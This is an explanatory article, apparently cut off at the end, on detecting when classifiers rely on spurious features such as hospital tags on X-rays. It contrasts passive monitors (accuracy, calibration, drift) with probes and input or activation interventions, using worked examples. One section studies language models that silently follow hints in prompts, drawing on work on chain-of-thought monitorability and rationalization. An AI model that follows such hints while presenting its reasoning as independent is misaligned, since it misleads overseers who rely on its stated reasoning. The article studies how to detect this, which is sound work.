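# Detecting reliance on spurious features: output monitoring compared with probes of internal representations

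## Models that are right for the wrong reason, and the tools used to check them

In machine learning, a spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the correct answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A model that relies on such a feature can be right most of the time, but it goes wrong when the feature stops predicting the answer. Engineers can look for this reliance in the model's outputs, which most monitoring tools track, or in its internal representations, the numbers the network computes between input and answer. To examine those numbers, they often train a second, much smaller model called a probe.

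*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who builds models that detect knee arthritis in X-rays. The engineer receives a finished ResNet-50, a standard neural network for images, that a hospital is about to use. The model bases its answers on a hospital tag, a marker in the image that has no bearing on the knee's condition, and nobody has told the engineer about it.

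The example is hypothetical, but the conditions for it are common in hospital data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied chest X-rays from three American hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Technicians place a small metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens look different at each hospital. Of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. Knowing which of these two hospitals an image came from therefore reveals a good deal about whether the patient has pneumonia, even without examining the lungs.

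### How a classifier comes to use the tag

A classifier is a function that takes an input *x*, here an X-ray, and returns a label *y*, here "arthritis" or "healthy". Nobody writes the rule by hand. The engineer collects *n* examples with known labels and chooses a loss function ℓ, which is large when the model's answer is bad. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters θ, often millions of numbers, to make the total loss as small as possible:

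$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Nothing in this expression refers to knees, so a rule based on the joint and a rule based on the corner of the film are equally good if they give the same answers on the training examples. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) points out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set, and developers have only limited control over which of them the algorithm finds.

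Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the matter bluntly: to a classifier, "a tail" is no more natural than any other equally predictive feature. They define a feature *f* as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels written as +1 and −1, the feature is useful to the degree ρ if

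$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

which means that the product of label and feature is at least ρ on average. Some invented numbers show what this implies for the knee. Let half the patients have arthritis, and let the tag appear on 90% of the arthritic knees and 10% of the healthy ones. Write +1 for "tag" and −1 for "no tag". The feature then matches the label nine times in ten, and the average product is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

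A narrowed gap between the bones, by contrast, is a real sign of arthritis. This makes it a core feature, one that bears on the label because of what the task is. If the network can extract it only well enough to match the label eight times in ten, the average product of feature and label is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In the simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider, each unit of weight on a feature lowers the loss by this average. Weight on the tag therefore lowers the loss more than the same weight on the narrowed gap.

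The spurious feature is often easier to compute as well. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the example of a photograph of a boat, where the blue background is a simpler way to reduce the loss than the boat, so the model may neglect the boat. A tag with the same letters in the same corner is among the simplest visual patterns.

### Spurious, irrelevant and fragile features

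Most features that are irrelevant to the task do no harm. If the brightness of the film varies at random from patient to patient, its average product with the label is close to zero, and the model does not learn to use it. The tag is spurious because it happens to predict the label even though it is just as irrelevant to arthritis.

Language researchers tend to use the word "spurious" more widely. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares a director's name in a film review with the word "not" in a pair of sentences, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts the other. It scores each feature on two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the true label changes if the feature changes. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example that lacks it produces the label. The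 name "Spielberg" scores low on both. "Not" scores high on necessity because removing it can remove a contradiction, as when "the differential will not grow" contradicts an earlier sentence. It scores low on sufficiency because many sentences with "not" contradict nothing.

Joshi and colleagues count both features as spurious, because neither is enough to determine the label. Under the definition given at the start, only the director's name is spurious, and "not" is a core feature that a model can use too crudely. Swapping the director's name should not change a good model's prediction about a film, but deleting the "not" often should change its prediction about the sentence pair. A tester who treats every change of output as a fault will therefore mark some correct behaviour as wrong.

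A fragile feature is something else again. Ilyas and colleagues, who use the term "non-robust", imagine an adversary who may alter the input by any δ from a permitted set Δ, for instance changes too faint for the eye. A useful feature is robust if it still agrees with the label on average after the worst such change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

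for some γ above zero. A useful feature that fails this test for every γ from zero upward is fragile. Fragility says nothing about whether the feature belongs to the task. A fine pattern in the grain of the bone could be a true sign of disease and still vanish under a little noise. A metal token, on the other hand, survives a good deal of noise and remains spurious.

A fragile output does not always come from a fragile feature, either. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes altered inputs that exploit fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular model's weights. A model whose answer changes under faint noise may have such a blind spot, so the change is not evidence either way about whether the model relies on hospital tags.

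Statisticians define a spurious correlation as one without causation, but this definition fits machine learning badly. The height of the tide and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon, and neither causes the other. Their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, yet a model could use one to predict the other fairly well. Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers on spurious correlations and found only 12 that used a causal definition. Far more judged a correlation by whether it generalises to new data (44% of the papers) or is relevant to the task (36%). Others considered whether it does harm (28%) or whether a human would use it (18%), and some papers applied several of these standards.

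The standards can disagree. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so tubes appear in many of the X-rays labelled "collapsed lung". A model that detects tubes may generalise well, since the same treatment is common elsewhere. But Zech and colleagues note that in an emergency department it could miss the condition in patients who have not yet been treated. Relevance seems the better standard here, although applying it requires someone who knows the medicine to say what is relevant. Adebayo and colleagues likewise hold that only domain expertise can finally settle whether a signal is spurious. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) turns this idea into a checklist, on which developers flag variables that are implausible as causes of the outcome but may accompany it because of workflow, equipment or institutional habit. The hospital tag is one such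 variable, and no calculation on images and labels alone would identify it as one.

### What the usual monitors measure

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that most methods for monitoring deployed models look only at the inputs, the predictions and, where available, the true labels. Metrics based on these data are passive output monitors, which summarise the model's ordinary traffic without altering any inputs to see what happens.

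Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. Measuring it requires true labels, which can arrive late or never. A hospital, for instance, may have to wait for a specialist's diagnosis before it knows whether the model was right. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 studies and lists what engineers do in the meantime. For example, they run a second model on the same task and see where the two disagree, or they track confidence, which is usually the probability that the model assigns to its chosen label.

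Confidence is informative only if it means what it appears to mean. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence agrees with the share of its predictions that are correct, so that of all the scans it labels with 80% confidence, about 80% turn out to be right. The common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. As *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains it, one sorts the *n* predictions by confidence into *M* equally spaced bins, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

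$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin *m*. For example, 100 scans might fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 scans with an average confidence of 0.9. The model gets 54 of them right, an accuracy of 0.9, so the gap is zero. The second bin has 40 scans with an average confidence of 0.7. The model gets 24 of them right, an accuracy of 0.6, so the gap is 0.1. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

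The weights make a bin with few scans count less than a bin with many. This can hide a large error in a small bin, so *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends that risk-averse users also check the maximum gap, which is 0.1 in this example.

Drift monitors compare current data with past data and can work without labels. Input drift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(X_old) ≠ P(X_new), for example when a hospital buys a new scanner and its images come out darker. Prediction drift is a change in the distribution of the model's predictions, P(Ŷ_old) ≠ P(Ŷ_new), for example when the share of "arthritis" predictions rises from 20% to 35%. Many of the tools in the review by Naveed and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of the training scans and 65% of this month's scans fall below a certain brightness,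 and no other cut-off gives a larger gap, the statistic is 0.25.

Concept drift is a change in how the label depends on the input, P(Y | X_old) ≠ P(Y | X_new). Leest and colleagues say it is the kind of drift that usually degrades performance, and that it is hard to detect because it involves a variable the monitor does not observe.

### How to score a detector

Any method for detecting reliance, whether it uses outputs or internals, must itself be scored. Suppose an auditor has seven models, three of which rely on a tag, and a detector that rates how suspicious each model looks. The three that rely on the tag get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the other four get 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

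The auditor has to choose a threshold. At 0.85, the detector flags one of the three models that rely on a spurious feature and none of the four that don't. At 0.35, it flags all three, but also one of the other four, which scored 0.8. The false-alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of models not relying on a spurious feature that the detector flags anyway, so it is 0 at the first threshold and 25% at the second. Even a low rate can lead to a lot of wasted work when few models rely on spurious features. Among 1,000 models that don't, a 5% rate produces 50 false alarms.

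Moving the threshold through all its values traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of positive cases caught against the false-alarm rate. The tutorial *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) notes that the area under this curve, the AUROC, is 1 for an ideal detector and 0.5 for guessing. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves that the AUROC equals the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one.

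One can therefore compute AUROC by counting pairs. Three guilty and four innocent models make 12 guilty-innocent pairs. The guilty model with a score of 0.9 outscores all four innocent ones, and those with 0.7 and 0.4 outscore three each. That puts 10 of the 12 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

*Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) warns that quite different curves can have the same area. If the guilty models instead score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the innocent ones 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the AUROC is again 10/12. This detector finds two of the three guilty models without any false alarms, but to catch the third, the auditor must accept a false-alarm rate of 50%.

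### Inside the network

A neural network computes its answer in stages called layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before, forms many weighted sums of them, and applies a simple function to the results. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and the full list of them for one input is that layer's representation of the input. The same X-ray therefore has a representation at each layer, from early ones close to the pixels to late ones closer to the answer.

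The last step is usually the plainest. *ShortcutProbe* (2025), a paper on finding and removing shortcuts, splits the model accordingly into a feature extractor, which turns the image into a representation, and a classifier on top. This final classifier is the readout layer. In the notation of Ilyas and colleagues, for a task with two labels, it computes

$$C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_{f} w_f \, f(x)\Big)$$

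where each *f*(*x*) is one activation in the second-to-last layer, *w_f* is its weight, *b* is a constant, and the sign of the total gives the label. Suppose one of these activations is high whenever the tag is present. If its weight is large, the tag can decide the diagnosis. If its weight is zero, that activation contributes nothing to the answer, although anybody who inspects the representation can still read the tag from it.

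A probe is a small classifier, often linear like the readout layer, trained to predict some property of the input from the model's activations. *Probing the Probes* (2025), for instance, trains probes to separate activations for inputs that contain a concept from activations for inputs that do not.

The engineer monitoring the knee model sees high accuracy, confidence that matches it, and no drift in the inputs or predictions. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cautions that strong performance figures alone do not reveal whether a model has learned clinically relevant features. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, consider a classifier that uses the facility code in the corner of every scan. They note that a benchmark of new scans from the same institution will not expose this, and that problems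 begin at a clinic whose scanner stamps the code somewhere else or not at all. Scans from other hospitals are a better test, but DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, argue that even these cannot ensure that a system relies on the disease. If every monitor reads normal, the engineer needs another way to find out whether the model depends on the tag.

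## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

Three claims about the hospital tag are easy to confuse: that it correlates with arthritis in the data, that the knee model encodes it, and that the model relies on it. The correlation is a property of the images and labels, and would exist without any model. The model encodes the tag if someone could tell from its activations whether the tag is present. It relies on the tag if changing only the tag would change some of its answers.

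A model does not necessarily rely on a feature that correlates strongly with the label. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same sentence pairs. The task was to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In some pairs, the first sentence contains "always" or "every" and the second contains "never" or "no". The odds of a contradiction are ten times as high in these pairs as in the rest, but neither model relied on this surface pattern. BERT relied on three other patterns that RoBERTa did not. The training data can therefore show only which features a model might have picked up.

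A model can encode a feature without relying on it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a network that encodes how deeply brackets are nested but loses no accuracy on the harder test sequences when the researchers erase that information.

### The counterfactual definition

The words "would change" make reliance a causal claim. The philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 theory opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), held that a cause makes a difference from what would have happened without it. To imagine its absence, Lewis kept the past as it was and changed only the event in question. The right comparison is therefore the same film of the same knee, with no tag in the corner. An engineer who reasons that without the tag the film would have come from another hospital, where fewer patients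 are ill, has changed too much.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the opposite of reliance a formal definition. Let *Z* be the feature, and let *X*(*z*) be the input one would have seen had *Z* taken the value *z*, with all else fixed. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

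except perhaps on a set of inputs with probability zero. For the tag, *z* is either "present" or "absent". The model relies on the tag if this equality fails, so that some patients would get a different prediction.

The tag can cause the model's diagnosis even though it does not cause arthritis. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) distinguishes the true features of an object from the numbers that an algorithm receives. Those numbers cause the algorithm's output, even if nobody knows how the true features influence one another in the world.

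Reliance also differs from statistical relevance. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) calls a feature conditionally irrelevant if it adds no information about the label beyond what all the other features provide, and functionally irrelevant if the prediction never changes with it. The tag could be conditionally irrelevant, because it would add nothing to a perfect reading of the joint, and still affect the predictions of a network that reads joints badly.

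### Measuring reliance

Adebayo and colleagues measure reliance by adding a feature to inputs that lack it. Their spurious score concerns a signal *c*, such as the tag, and the class *j* that it accompanies in training. Writing *x* + *c* for the input with the signal added, the score is

$$\mathrm{SC} = P\big[\,f(x+c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j,\ c \text{ not in } x\,\big]$$

The knee model labels 80 of 200 untagged films "arthritis" and 120 "healthy". The engineer pastes the tag onto those 120, and 108 of them switch to "arthritis", so the score is 108/120 = 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious if its score is above 0.85, and normal if its score stays below 0.1 for every class and every signal they tested. They chose these limits to get clear cases for an experiment. A model that switches 60 of the 120 films scores 0.5 and meets neither definition, although the tag changes half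 of those diagnoses.

A language model can rely on a suggestion in its prompt in much the same way. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, put each question to a model twice, once with a sentence in which the user suggests an answer and once without it. If ŷ₁ is the answer with the hint and ŷ₀ the answer without it, the label for hint-reliance is

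$$Y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat y_1 \neq \hat y_0 \text{ and } \hat y_1 = y_{\text{hint}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table shows invented results for 100 questions. The names for the three most common patterns come from *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026).

| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Name | Questions | *Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
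| The hinted one | The hinted one | Aligned | 30 | 0 |
| Another | The hinted one | Motivated | 25 | 1 |
| Another | The same as before | Resistant | 38 | 0 |
| Another | A third answer | – | 3 | 0 |
| The hinted one | Another | – | 4 | 0 |

The total effect is the rate of the hinted answer with the hint minus its rate without the hint. Here the model gives the hinted answer to 55 questions with the hint and 34 without it, so the total effect is 21 percentage points. This is lower than the count of 25 motivated answers because the hint also made the model switch away from the hinted answer on four questions.

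The total effect can be negative. Ferreira and colleagues hinted at the correct answer to a set of school maths problems. A model trained to answer without any reasoning steps answered 25.5% of the problems correctly without the hint and 47.5% with it, an effect of +22.0 points. For CODI, a model that reasons in vectors instead of words, the hint lowered the rate from 55.5% to 30.7%, an effect of −24.8 points. The hint changed many of CODI's answers, but more of them moved away from the hinted answer than toward it.

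A model that repeats a hint may have reached the same answer unaided, and the answer alone can't show which happened, so the model is asked both with and without the hint. Ferreira and colleagues hint at correct answers to get more of these aligned cases, in which the hint matches the unhinted answer. Wrong hints chosen at random matched the unhinted answers of CODI and a related model on fewer than 1% of the maths problems. With so few aligned cases, a monitor could detect reliance by checking whether the answer equals the hint.

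Random sampling can also make a model appear to rely on a hint when it doesn't. The models in both papers normally pick the most likely next word, so a prompt always gets the same answer. A model that samples its words may give the hinted answer half the time, with or without the hint. In 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases, running each prompt once would then produce the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it, which would look motivated even though the hint had no influence. Lewis's later account of causes that work by chance suggests comparing the probability of the answer with and without the hint, which in practice means running each prompt many times.

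### One input or a whole distribution

A hospital deciding whether to buy the knee model needs to know how often the tag affects the model's predictions, while a doctor looking at one film needs to know whether it affected the prediction for that patient. In a test on one input from *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), erasing a planted marker from a picture of a handwritten 7 changed the prediction from 0 to 7.

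*HullProbe* (2026) measures ship classifiers' reliance on a feature across many inputs. The researchers planted a colour cue, recoloured the hulls and counted how many correct predictions flipped. Across 35 configurations, this flip rate correlated at −0.97 with worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and colour that the model handled worst. An average over inputs can therefore be a good guide to harm, at least when the researchers know the cue.

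A model with a low average spurious score can still rely on the spurious feature for some inputs. A knee model might use the tag only when the film is too dark to show the joint. If 3% of films are that dark, its spurious score may be about 0.03, which counts as normal, even though the tag determines the diagnosis for those patients. At a clinic with an old scanner, where 40% of films are that dark, the same model would score about 0.4. The score depends on the inputs as well as the model, so an engineer should compute it on inputs like those the model will receive.

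Reliance on a single input can also be legitimate. A film's title normally has no bearing on whether a review is favourable, but Joshi and colleagues point to a review that compares a film with *Titanic*, where changing that title could change what the reviewer means.

### Features that back each other up or work together

Suppose X-ray films can carry a facility code, a tag, or both. One model predicts arthritis if it detects either mark, and another only if it detects both.

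| Tag | Code | "Either" model | "Both" model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Healthy | Healthy |
| Yes | No | Arthritis | Healthy |
| No | Yes | Arthritis | Healthy |
| Yes | Yes | Arthritis | Arthritis |

On a film with both marks, removing only the tag or only the code leaves the "either" model's prediction unchanged. An engineer who tries one removal at a time will wrongly conclude that neither mark matters. Philosophers illustrate the same problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown.

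The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Christopher Hitchcock's solution, which is to suppose that Billy did not throw and then ask whether Suzy's throw makes a difference. It does, so each throw counts as a cause. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) uses a definition under which the pair is the cause, because the outcome changes only if both change. Under either account, an auditor would run much the same test, varying the marks together as well as singly. In Veitch and colleagues' terms, the "either" model is not invariant to the tag as long as some films lack the code, but on a film with both marks, its answer depends on the pair.

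*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies the puzzle to the internal components of neural networks, several of which often do similar work. It recommends both removing a component where it is active and injecting it where it is not. The same advice suits input features. Adding the tag to a film with neither mark reveals the "either" model's reliance on it, and removing the tag from a film with both marks reveals the "both" model's. The spurious score only adds signals, so the "both" model scores zero if the test films carry no codes.

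A single number tells the two cases apart. Write *f*(1,0) for the prediction with the tag alone, *f*(0,1) for the code alone, and so on, with arthritis as 1 and healthy as 0. The interaction is

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

It is −1 for the "either" model and +1 for the "both" model. The number of combinations grows quickly, from four with two features to more than a million with twenty. Mueller accepts that nobody can test them all and suggests a step-by-step search as a compromise.

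Some redundancy is easier to see in probabilities than in labels. Suppose a model adds 3 points for the tag and 3 for the code, subtracts 2, and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function. With both marks, the total is 4 and the probability of arthritis is 98%. Without the tag, the total is 1 and the probability drops to 73%, although the label stays the same. Mueller notes that effects in neural networks often add up in this way. When Mueller wrote, fully redundant causes acting at the same time had not yet been found in large language models.

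A model may copy a correct hint on a question that it would have solved without it. Under the counterfactual definition, this is not reliance, because the hint made no difference to the answer. *Y* is 0 in this case, so a label of 0 does not show that the model ignored the hint.

### Edits that change too much or too little

The definition keeps everything else fixed, but this is rarely possible with real edits. Erasing the tag may leave a black rectangle unlike anything the network has seen, and the rectangle, rather than the missing tag, could then change the prediction. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this problem for interventional methods in general, since they create inputs unlike the training data. Pasting a similar rectangle elsewhere on the film provides a rough control.

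Changing one feature of a text tends to change others. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model rewrite sentences to remove a pattern, and when several suspect patterns occurred together, the model removed them all. The measured effect is therefore an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. The edits mostly preserved the meaning that determines the label, which was still correct in 94 of the 100 edits checked.

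An edit can also leave too much in place to reveal what a model relies on. Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT on 13 features, mostly particular words, that correlate strongly with the sentiment of film reviews, and found that it relied on none of them. BERT could still pay attention to words of praise in general, because the edits had to preserve the sentiment, and other words of praise or blame presumably led it to the same prediction.

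Core features that depend on context, such as "not", need a different test, because a changed prediction after the edit shows only that the word is necessary to the model's answer. Joshi and colleagues explain that testing whether the model treats the word as sufficient requires examples that all contain it but have different labels. Those examples must differ in some other way, and that difference may cause the model's errors.

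For example, a model may rely on word overlap, assuming that one sentence follows from another because the two share most of their words. On pairs with high overlap where the second sentence does not follow, RoBERTa-large scored 93.6% when the pairs came from the same kind of data it was trained on. It scored 56.2% on HANS, a test set built to detect reliance on overlap. But HANS also uses constructions that are rare in the training data, such as passives, so the lower score doesn't separate reliance on overlap from difficulty with unfamiliar grammar.

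### Four kinds of evidence

An auditor can work with a model's outputs or its activations, and can either observe them or intervene.

| | Through outputs | Through activations |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Accuracy, calibration, drift, results by group | Probes |
| Intervene | Edit the input and compare answers | Patch or erase activations and compare answers |

Observing outputs can reveal a pattern that reliance would explain. Veitch and colleagues prove that if the label shapes the input, as a disease shapes an X-ray, then a counterfactually invariant model's predictions are independent of the feature among cases with the same true label. Suppose the knee model detects arthritis in 95% of arthritic knees with a tag and 60% of those without. If the data meet that assumption, the model is not invariant. But if technicians tag mostly the severe cases, a model that uses only the joint could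 show the same difference. A model that passes the check may still not be invariant, because independence is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Veitch and colleagues regard this insufficiency as a fundamental limit of observational data.

Features that always occur together are even harder to tell apart. *MCIR* (2026) shows that when one feature exactly duplicates another, statistical dependence alone cannot identify the original. If every tagged film also carries the code, ordinary traffic cannot show whether the model relies on the tag or the code.

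Intervening on inputs tests the definition directly. If the auditor edits only the tag and the diagnosis changes, the model relies on the tag for that film. The auditor doesn't need access to the network's internals, but must already suspect a particular feature. The engineer in the knee example has never heard of the tag, so would not think to remove it.

Observing activations can establish that a model encodes a feature. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) describes readability as a property of the activation, not of the computation that follows. Full knowledge of a layer could in principle rule out reliance. If all information must pass through that layer and the tag doesn't affect its activations, the tag doesn't affect the output. A failed probe is much weaker evidence against reliance, because another probe might have succeeded.

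Researchers can also train a probe on the label *Y*, so that it predicts whether the model relied on the hint rather than detecting the hint itself. Both Ferreira and colleagues and Mirtaheri and Belkin do this. Once trained, such a probe needs only one run of the model, but its training labels come from pairs of runs. Its output on a new input is a prediction of what a second run would show.

**Intervening on activations** can establish that the network uses what it encodes. In activation patching, as Mueller describes it, the researcher runs a model on "The managers" and records one component's activation. The researcher then runs the model on "The manager" with that component's activation replaced by the recorded one, and checks whether the model now favours "are" over "is". For the knee model, the researcher would patch an activation from a tagged film into the run on an untagged copy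 of the same film. The EEG paper instead erases information, and requires that this do more damage than erasing a random part of the activation.

Even together, a probe and a patch do not quite prove that a model relies on a feature of the input. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder did not save the hiker. Similarly, the tag may raise an activation, and that activation may make "arthritis" a more likely output, while a second effect of the tag cancels the increase. An engineer who has established both links still has to edit the film to learn whether the tag changes the diagnosis.

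## Why accuracy, calibration and drift can stay unchanged

Passive output monitors cost less than edits or patches, because they run on data that a hospital already collects. The argument that they can miss a model's reliance on the tag is short:

1. A passive monitor computes its readings from a model's ordinary inputs, predictions and labels. If these have the same distribution for two models, the readings do too.
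2. Two models can have the same distribution of inputs, predictions and labels while using different features.
3. So no passive monitor can tell two such models apart on that data.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of a passive monitor. Premise 2 needs an example, and it holds more fully for some data than for others.

### Two models with the same record

Suppose half of all patients have arthritis, and the label *y* records whether a patient has it. On each film, the gap between the bones (the core feature, *c*) is either narrow or normal, and the tag (the spurious feature, *s*) is either present or absent. This time the gap and the tag each match the label with probability 0.9. Their errors are independent, so a misleading gap on one patient's film makes a misleading tag no more or less likely.

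Model A predicts arthritis when the gap is narrow. Model B predicts arthritis when the tag is present. Both always state a confidence of 0.9. On 1,000 films, the expected counts are:

| Gap | Tag | Films | With arthritis | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Yes | 410 | 405 | Arthritis | Arthritis |
| Narrow | No | 90 | 45 | Arthritis | Healthy |
| Normal | Yes | 90 | 45 | Healthy | Arthritis |
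| Normal | No | 410 | 5 | Healthy | Healthy |

Model A is right on 405 + 45 + 45 + 405 = 900 films, and model B is also right on 900. Both are 90% confident and 90% accurate, so both have an expected calibration error of zero. Both predict arthritis for 500 patients, and the input drift monitor gives the same reading for both because they receive the same films. Yet they disagree on 180 films (18%), and each is right on half of those.

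Choosing the more accurate model would not help, because no rule based on the gap and the tag can be more than 90% accurate. Where the gap and the tag disagree, half the patients have arthritis, so any rule gets half of those films wrong. A model that used both could give more informative confidences, about 99% where they agree and 50% where they disagree, but it would not be more accurate.

A passive comparison of predictions with the tag does separate the two models. Model B's predictions match the tag on all 1,000 films, and model A's match it on only 820. An engineer who had recorded the tag could notice this difference, which is the idea behind measuring accuracy by group. The usual monitors miss it because they track inputs separately from predictions and check predictions only against labels. If the gap and the tag always agreed, this comparison would not separate the models either,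 and premise 2 would hold completely.

### Accuracy and calibration in trained networks

In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) built data in which the spurious and core features agreed perfectly. Each image consisted of two small pictures, with the top one treated as spurious and the bottom one as core. In one dataset, the top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, the bottom half was a coat or a dress, and either half alone determined the label. A ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 99.95% on new images of the same kind. When the researchers blanked the top half, it scored 50.75%, about the same as guessing.

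They then replaced the digits with photographs of airplanes and automobiles, which are harder to tell apart than a coat and a dress. The network trained on these images scored 99.12% on new ones and 98.95% with the top half blanked, so it had learned to use the clothing. Because this second network stayed accurate on half-blank images, the unusual input alone probably doesn't explain the first network's collapse.

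The ordinary test scores of the two networks differ by less than a point, and the network that relied on the spurious half scores higher. The same was true in the other two pairs of datasets that Murali and colleagues compared, so choosing the most accurate network would have meant choosing the one that relied on the spurious feature each time.

Low calibration error doesn't show that a model avoids shortcuts either. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz trained five language models on eight text classification tasks. They counted a prediction as shortcut-based when the words that contributed most to it were also among those most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. When the models sorted news by topic, 92% to 97% of predictions were shortcut-based, depending on the model, and the expected calibration error was 0.01 for all five. When they detected hate speech,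 the shares were similar, at 92% to 95%, but the calibration error ranged from 0.36 to 0.48. Bihani and Rayz explain that calibration error differed because the news shortcuts mostly led to correct answers and the hate-speech shortcuts more often led to wrong ones.

Bihani and Rayz also conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their figures support this less well. When judging whether sentences were grammatical, BERT had the highest share of shortcut-based predictions (67%) and the lowest calibration error (0.11). When classifying questions, however, it again had the highest share (97%) but by far the worst calibration error (0.39). Their measure also counts words such as "awesome" in a film review as shortcuts, although these words are central to the review's sentiment. A safer conclusion is that a model can have a low calibration error and still rely heavily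 on cue words.

### When the tag becomes random

So far, the tag has continued to predict arthritis. Suppose the hospital changes its routine and technicians tag half the films at random. Model A stays at 90% accuracy because the gap still matches the label nine times in ten, but model B falls to 50% because the tag now matches the label only half the time.

A drift monitor that checks one feature at a time misses this. Half the films have a narrow gap and half have a tag, as before, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for each feature is zero. Model B still predicts arthritis for half the patients with a confidence of 0.9. The only change in the inputs is that the gap and the tag agree on 50% of films instead of 82%.

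A test on the joint distribution of the two features would catch the change quickly. Among 100 films, the two marks used to agree on about 82, give or take 4, and now they agree on about 50. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) makes the more general point that a change in how features depend on one another can still be detectable even if each feature keeps its own distribution. With real X-rays, the monitor doesn't receive the gap and the tag as separate columns, so a joint test has to find the change among many thousands of pixels.

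Running model A alongside model B would also reveal the change, because the share of films on which they disagree rises from 18% to 50%. The comparison works only because the two models use different features. A second model that also used the tag would agree with model B on every film before and after the change.

### When only the labels change

Covariate drift changes the distribution of inputs but leaves P(Y | X), the relation between inputs and labels, unchanged, whereas concept drift changes that relation. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) also uses the names virtual drift and real drift. Random tagging involves both, because the frequencies of the combinations of gap and tag change, and among films with a narrow gap and no tag, the share from patients with arthritis rises from 50% to 90%.

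Concept drift can also happen alone. Suppose technicians used to tag patients whom a specialist had referred, so the tag carried information that the gap did not. Now they tag by glancing at the film. The tag still agrees with the gap on 82% of films, but it no longer adds information about the label, which matches the gap with probability 0.9 regardless of the tag.

Model B is now right in two situations: when the tag agrees with the gap and the gap matches the label, and when the tag disagrees with the gap and the gap does not match the label. Its accuracy is

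$$0.82 \times 0.9 + 0.18 \times 0.1 = 0.756$$

It falls from 90% to 75.6%. Every combination of gap and tag is exactly as common as before, so there is no input drift for even a joint test to detect.

The table compares the monitors' readings under each kind of tagging.

| Reading | Needs labels? | At the start | Random tagging | Tagging by eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films with a narrow gap | No | 50% | 50% | 50% |
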